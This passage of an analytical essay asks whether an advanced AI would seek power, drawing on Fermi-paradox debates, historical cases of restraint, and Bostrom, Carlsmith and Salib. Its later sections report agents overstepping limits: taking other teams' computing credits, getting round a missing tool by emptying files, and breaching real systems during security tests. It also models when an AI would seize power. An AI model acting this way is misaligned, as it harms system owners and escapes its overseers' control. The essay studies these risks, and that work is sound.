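A restraint that affects every civilization would avoid the fallacy. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, proposes that no civilization can sustain exponential growth, so fast expanders collapse before they fill the galaxy. Wright and colleagues answer that even slow colonization would take less than a billion years. The physicist Claudius Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, questions the assumption that a civilization dedicated to expansion will remain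 so forever. If expanders sometimes lose interest, the galaxy could contain a stable number of them without being full. But when one colony loses interest, its sister colonies may carry on, so the number stays stable only if colonies stop expanding about as fast as new ones start.

Others doubt that advanced civilizations would want to expand. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Nielsen, 2017) quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that people who had become nearly immortal would avoid dangerous journeys and have to limit their numbers strictly. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand more of their decisions to AI, which may see no point in expansion if the main motives for expanding are prestige and romance. Ivliev objects that some expansion would still make sense as insurance, since a civilization with copies of its knowledge around several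 stars is harder to destroy.

An empty sky can't settle the matter, because we would see one whether every civilization had stopped expanding or none had ever existed.

In this debate, the closest parallel to a united China is a single authority that controls who may leave. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) discusses a version for the whole galaxy, in which the first civilization to spread imposes rules on all later ones. *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, considers a version for one planet. Hanson expects governments to grow larger and more capable until one rules the world. That government might forbid anyone to leave for other stars, because colonists might have powerful descendants who would return and contest control of the Earth. Once technological change had run its course, the government would no longer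 need to adapt and could last indefinitely. Hanson considers this the main obstacle to spreading through space, and he would like humanity to avoid it.

The ban would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Hanson estimates that the Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years. If the chance of an expedition escaping were one in a million each year, one would probably escape within the first million years. The yearly risk would have to be below about 1.4 in a billion for the ban to have a better than even chance of lasting the full half a billion years. No human institution has come close to that reliability, though none has ruled the whole world with mature technology either.

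### An agent without rivals

Hanson's world government is a singleton, the kind of agent that Bostrom expected to seek unlimited resources, but Hanson expects it to stay at home because of its goals. If its main goal is to remain in control, distant colonies are a threat, much as Satsuma's ocean-going ships were a threat to the shogun. It would have a reason to send probes, and to look for a way to keep them loyal, if it wanted something that more matter and energy would help to produce.

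History can't easily show whether an agent without competitors would expand, because nearly all expanding societies had rivals. Meiji Japan armed itself because it feared the Western powers, and European kings sent out ships partly because other kings did. If competition drove most past expansion, these cases are weak evidence about an agent that has no competitors. Such an agent might still expand for Bostrom's reasons, but his argument depends on how useful resources are and how easy they are to get, and examples of conquest add almost nothing to it. Cases of restraint are equally weak evidence. The shoguns gave up foreign trade to keep their lords weak, and a ruler with no lords to fear would not have that reason.

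Some expansion doesn't fit this explanation. Zakaria found that the United States tended to expand when no foreign power threatened it, which looks more like ambition than a response to pressure. Schmookler could reply that centuries of competition had already favoured leaders who enjoyed power for its own sake. If he is right, even unforced conquests reflect a history of rivalry, and an agent with a different history might not enjoy power in that way.

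## Would the reasons these societies stopped also stop an advanced AI?

Bostrom argued that a singleton would have reason to perfect useful technologies, but in a footnote he gave five reasons why it might still leave some undeveloped. It might have no use for a technology, or developing it might not be worthwhile. One of its final values might forbid the technology. If the singleton was unsure of holding together, it might avoid technologies that could break it apart or make a breakup more dangerous. It might also have made a binding commitment not to develop a technology, which would hold even if developing it later became convenient.

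Bostrom's list of reasons is about technologies, not land or money, and he did not mention any of the four societies. But each reason roughly matches something one of them did.

| Reason to hold back | Closest case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| No use for it | Japanese gunsmiths knew about flintlocks but kept making matchlocks | They could do without a better gun only while peace lasted |
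| Takes more than it is worth | Ming officials ended the treasure voyages | The treasury could afford the voyages, and the palace may have profited |
| A final value forbids it | Carthusian monks filled in the iron mines on their pasture | The same house later ran ironworks |
| Threatens internal stability | The Tokugawa banned ships large enough to cross the ocean | The shogun already had armed rivals at home |
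| A binding commitment | The first Ming emperor forbade his descendants to invade fifteen countries | Yongle invaded one of them eight years after the founder died |

The ban on large ships best matches Bostrom's example of a world government that avoids technologies that would help rebels, "even if they had some good uses". In Satsuma's hands, an ocean-going fleet would have been such a technology. The Amish fit the example less clearly. They refuse cars because their children might come to want a different life, which would also break up the group, but gradually and without a rebellion.

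### Would expansion be easy for an AI?

Ming officials complained that Yongle's voyages brought poor returns, and each new port was farther from home. That complaint would carry little weight for an AI with mature technology. Bostrom expects self-copying probes to let it expand with almost no investment, and the yearly gains would also grow. If an AI's territory spreads in every direction at a steady speed, the space it adds in year 200 has about four times the volume of the space it added in year 100. Bostrom notes that real growth would be less regular, because stars are unevenly scattered. Once the probes had filled the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, they could spread only sideways. The yearly gain would still rise, but in proportion to time instead of its square.

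Bostrom showed that an agent that discounts the future would keep launching probes once a launch was worthwhile. But its impatience might prevent it from ever developing the probe. If it values each year 10 per cent less than the year before, a benefit 50 years away counts for only about half a per cent of its full value (0.9<sup>50</sup>).

An AI without such probes would need chips, electricity and factories that already belong to somebody, so it would have to earn them or take them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when an AI would have reason to seek power, points out that the first superintelligent AI will arrive in a world where somewhat weaker AIs are already at work, some of them guarding computers against it, and where competing companies have systems nearly as strong. An AI there might decide that grabbing resources wasn't worth the trouble, as the Ming officials decided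 about another voyage, but it would have no reason to hold back once those obstacles were gone.

### Would it have a use for more?

A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom uses this example to show that an agent may prefer less intelligence when thinking takes up resources it could use for something else. Similarly, an AI with modest aims might have little use for a second planet.

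Many jobs people give AI are modest in this sense. Carlsmith imagines an AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help, but the AI would run out of time before it could benefit. Other jobs last much longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing somebody's retirement savings.

Some people hope that machines won't gather resources because they lack our evolved greed. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which shares its name with a book on AI risk, argues that greed isn't necessary. A robot fetching coffee will avoid a truck even without a survival instinct, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. The page is right that a machine can have such motives without greed, but its example supports only a small amount of acquisition. The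 robot needs to stay intact until it delivers the coffee, and it doesn't need a fleet of spare robots. Bostrom's point that an AI asked to make 32 paperclips might check them endlessly applies only if each check uses almost no resources.

A greater difficulty is that developers may not get the modest goal they intended. Carlsmith suggests that a model could learn a version of "harmlessness" that includes preventing harm in the distant future, which would give it an unintended, unlimited time horizon. One open-ended goal among a hundred limited ones could be enough to keep an AI expanding if expanding took almost no effort or resources. Guigo kept his monks' needs finite by fixing the number of monks, which any visiting prior could check by counting, but developers have no equally simple way to check which goals a model has learned.

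### Could designers give it an aversion to power?

Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence would have the values people associate with wisdom, such as "renunciation of material acquisitiveness". He thought designers might be able to build in such a value deliberately, but that an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to make. Tarsney likewise says that great intelligence does not guarantee "an intrinsic aversion to power". Neither rules out such an aversion. The Carthusians were restrained because Guigo wrote restraint into their customs and they admitted men who wanted to live that way, not because they were clever.

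However, an AI that avoided all power, as a hermit does, would be less useful than what AI companies want to sell. Carlsmith observes that an AI that runs a business can't be averse to every kind of power, since part of its job is to win customers and money. Its designers would have to make it averse only to the kinds they didn't intend, and an agent can often find a way around a narrow prohibition. For example, the Franciscans could not own a friary, so the pope owned it for them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a small modern example, in which a user forgot to give Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead.

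Carlsmith expects this weakness to matter more as AIs grow stronger. A dislike of lying, for example, may stop an AI whose only route to power requires it, but an AI with many routes can probably find one it doesn't mind.

An aversion to *having* power would be harder to get around than an aversion to particular ways of getting it. The early Carthusians had something like the first kind. They gave away even honest, unsolicited gifts, so a cleverer way of acquiring things would not have tempted them. But an AI with the same attitude to money would be bad at managing people's savings.

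### Would it trust its own copies?

An AI might not share the Amish fear that convenience will change the next generation. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He considers protecting goals even more basic than survival for software, because a program can move to another machine or make an exact duplicate of itself. If an AI could fix its goals permanently, it could use new technology and gather resources without the risk that its successors would have different goals.

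Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its goals on purpose. It might do so to become a partner others can trust, or to please someone who cares what it wants. It might want to have different values, much as people decide to have a child they expect to love but don't love yet. It might also drop a value that takes up storage and would almost never affect a decision. But the Cistercians' comfortable descendants did not choose to grow lax, and an AI that kept learning from new surroundings might also change in ways it hadn't chosen.

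An AI with perfectly stable goals would still have to worry about the agents it creates. Peter Salib, a law professor, gives this as the main reason to doubt that AIs will rush to make themselves more powerful in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Suppose an AI that wants paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The second AI starts to take apart the computers that the first one runs on, and the first is too weak to stop it. Salib argues that a more capable AI therefore threatens its maker for the same reasons that it would threaten people.

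Copying the goal doesn't necessarily help. If an AI and its copy each get credit only for the paperclips they make themselves, they will compete for the same wire. Carlsmith makes a similar point about identical copies of a model, which might each want power for itself, like clones of a ruthless egoist. Salib considers a safer design in which the old and new systems serve a single goal, stored in one place. But he thinks even an AI that rewrites its own code faces much the same difficulty as humans in getting a stronger system to have the right goals.

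A single shared goal would be especially hard to maintain across interstellar distances. A probe four light years from home would wait eight years for an answer to a question about its goal, so in practice it would have to carry its own copy of the goal. Suppose each act of copying has a one in a million chance of altering the goal. If the number of probes doubles each generation, their makers should expect about one altered probe by the twentieth generation, when there are about a million probes. Engineers can make copying errors far rarer, but error checks don't prevent a probe's goal from changing as it learns.

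Salib predicts that progress would pause for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI that capable should see the danger of a stronger successor before it knows how to make one safe. The prediction depends on this order, since an AI would still improve itself if it learned how before it saw the danger, or if it had already solved the problem of control. It also makes the large assumption that AIs would get their way, when companies can build stronger models whether or not the existing ones would want them to.

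If Salib is right, fear of rivals would limit what an AI builds more than how many resources it gathers. It could still cover a desert or a nearby moon with solar panels and mining machines too simple to have goals. The Tokugawa made a similar choice when they banned large ships but let Matsumae's merchants spread through Ezo.

### Could it bind itself?

The first Ming emperor could forbid his descendants to invade Vietnam, but he couldn't make them want to obey. An AI might be better able to make a commitment last. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others inspect it to confirm the change. Salib thinks AIs may escape arms races more easily than people do, so a group of AIs that feared stronger successors might manage to agree not to build any.

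The ability to make firm commitments can also cause conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, agents that are unsure what others have committed to may each commit to accepting only certain settlements and punishing anyone who insists on a different one. If two AIs each commit to taking at least 60 per cent of the asteroid belt, no division can satisfy both, and each must then carry out its threat.

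Nobody could hold a singleton to its word. A promise would restrain it only if it had made the promise while it still had equals and had come to value keeping it. The commitment would then work as a final value. The Moriori kept Nunuku's law in this way, even when breaking it might have saved them.

### When seeking power makes sense

Whether any of these reasons would stop an advanced AI depends on everything else the AI wants and can do. Carlsmith tries to set out what must be true before an AI would have good reason to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways its makers didn't intend.

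The AI must first be an agent that makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs much like this because such AIs make better assistants and employees, though he thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from AIs that don't meet these conditions.

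Going rogue must also look better to the AI than its best alternative, and Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have often been vague about this. He compares the AI to a woman who could steal $10 million from her employer. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

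Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *p* be the chance of success, *G* the value of the prize, *I* the agent's dislike of what it must do to win it, *F* the value of failing and *S* the value of staying honest. Going rogue is worthwhile when

*p*(*G* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

If *G* is 0.9, *I* is 0.1, *F* is 0 and *S* is 0.6, the woman should steal only if her chance of success is above 75 per cent, so at even odds she should keep her job.

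This is why poor odds protect people twice, as Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*: the AI is less likely to try to seize power, and less likely to succeed if it does. Suppose an AI with the same values as the woman has a 90 per cent chance of success. It tries, and probably succeeds. If better security cuts its chance to 60 per cent, the danger falls to zero instead of 60 per cent, because the AI now prefers to cooperate. Shulman also suggested building AIs whose demands people could easily meet, and making credible promises that would narrow the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it could gain by force. If such a promise raised *S* from 0.6 to 0.7, the AI would need an 87.5 per cent chance of success before it rebelled. This assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. One that wrongly put them at 90 per cent would still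 attack, and might do a lot of damage before it lost.

Hideyoshi's failure in Korea probably discouraged the Tokugawa in the same way. But a halt of this kind depends on an agent's options, and an AI's options may improve quickly. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for AI takeover involves an AI strong enough to seize the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI would be unlikely to fail and could avoid any route it disliked, so preferring power to its best alternative would be enough reason to seize it. Tarsney also thought the theory was most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach.

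Carlsmith thinks it plausible, but not certain, that one AI could gain such a lead if progress were very fast. He is less hopeful about avoiding a world in which several AIs could take over together. If people rely on some AIs to keep others in check, those AIs may join the ones they are meant to restrain. The shogun was stronger than any single lord, but an alliance of lords overthrew him.

Carlsmith recommends working on both an AI's motives and its options, as societies do when they teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors. Most of the historical societies that stopped expanding did so because their options were limited. The Carthusians refused land and gold because of what they wanted, and that kind of restraint is the most likely to last through an increase in power, as long as the motives don't change.

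### What current models take

Researchers can now observe whether AI agents gather more than a task requires. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. Together they did 2,800 tasks, in sets of ten in a row. An AI judge checked whether a model went beyond its task, such as by hoarding resources or giving itself permanent access. The judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Scores for acquiring resources averaged only 0.87 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate of power-seeking, at 5.6 per cent, but often because it started later tasks without being asked, which the researchers attribute partly to confusion.

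This behavior was more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged 1 per cent of the tasks that models finished within five turns, and 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. A model that is struggling has more reason to seek extra access, and more chances to make a mistake that looks like an attempt to gain power.

In a second experiment, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether usefulness was the cause. They gave ten models office-like jobs with an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5 per cent. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the approved method worked, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved method could not succeed, they took it in 37. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed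 the shortcut but it was useless for the task, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was useful.

This is some evidence for the step Thorstad questioned, from having an incentive to gather resources to pursuing them, because the models were more likely to take something when it would help. It is also evidence that a model may stop once it has what it needs, since in one run GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 credits from another team's budget. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, so the incentive alone didn't determine what a model would do.

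More serious incidents have happened outside such experiments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. Anthropic found that the models were willing to do harm to finish an exercise and tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task.

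In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a registration. When that failed, it found a free way to register and continued the exercise. An agent that wanted money for its own sake, or as a reserve, would have had reason to keep looking. Another model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, although it usually carried on when researchers replayed the episode from earlier points.

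Anthropic drew these conclusions about its own products, and METR, an outside research group, is investigating the same incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) interprets these incidents, and one at OpenAI, in much the same way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

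Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) fit this pattern less well. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, and that some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Leaving these behind is the closest any agent in these incidents came to storing up resources, though the agents may simply have failed to clean up.

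Reckless pursuit of a task and open-ended accumulation need different remedies. A reckless agent stops when the task is over, so clearer limits and better judgement about harm should help. An accumulating agent would use the end of one task to prepare for the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a check for training that might teach an AI to accumulate. Before training Mythos Preview, the company looked for training exercises that rewarded aims far beyond the immediate task, or in which gaining influence or resources would help to earn a high score. None rated highly on either measure. But the company admits that its separate search for exercises that could reward cheating had missed some.

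Under Carlsmith's conditions, we would therefore expect these low rates from agents with short jobs and little use for resources afterwards. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 turns per task, and they suggest that future tests last days or weeks so that an agent has time to benefit from what it gathers. Even then, researchers would need to choose the task carefully. If they told an agent to make a company as large as possible over five years, they would be telling it to gather resources. They would learn more by telling it what size was enough and seeing whether it stopped there.
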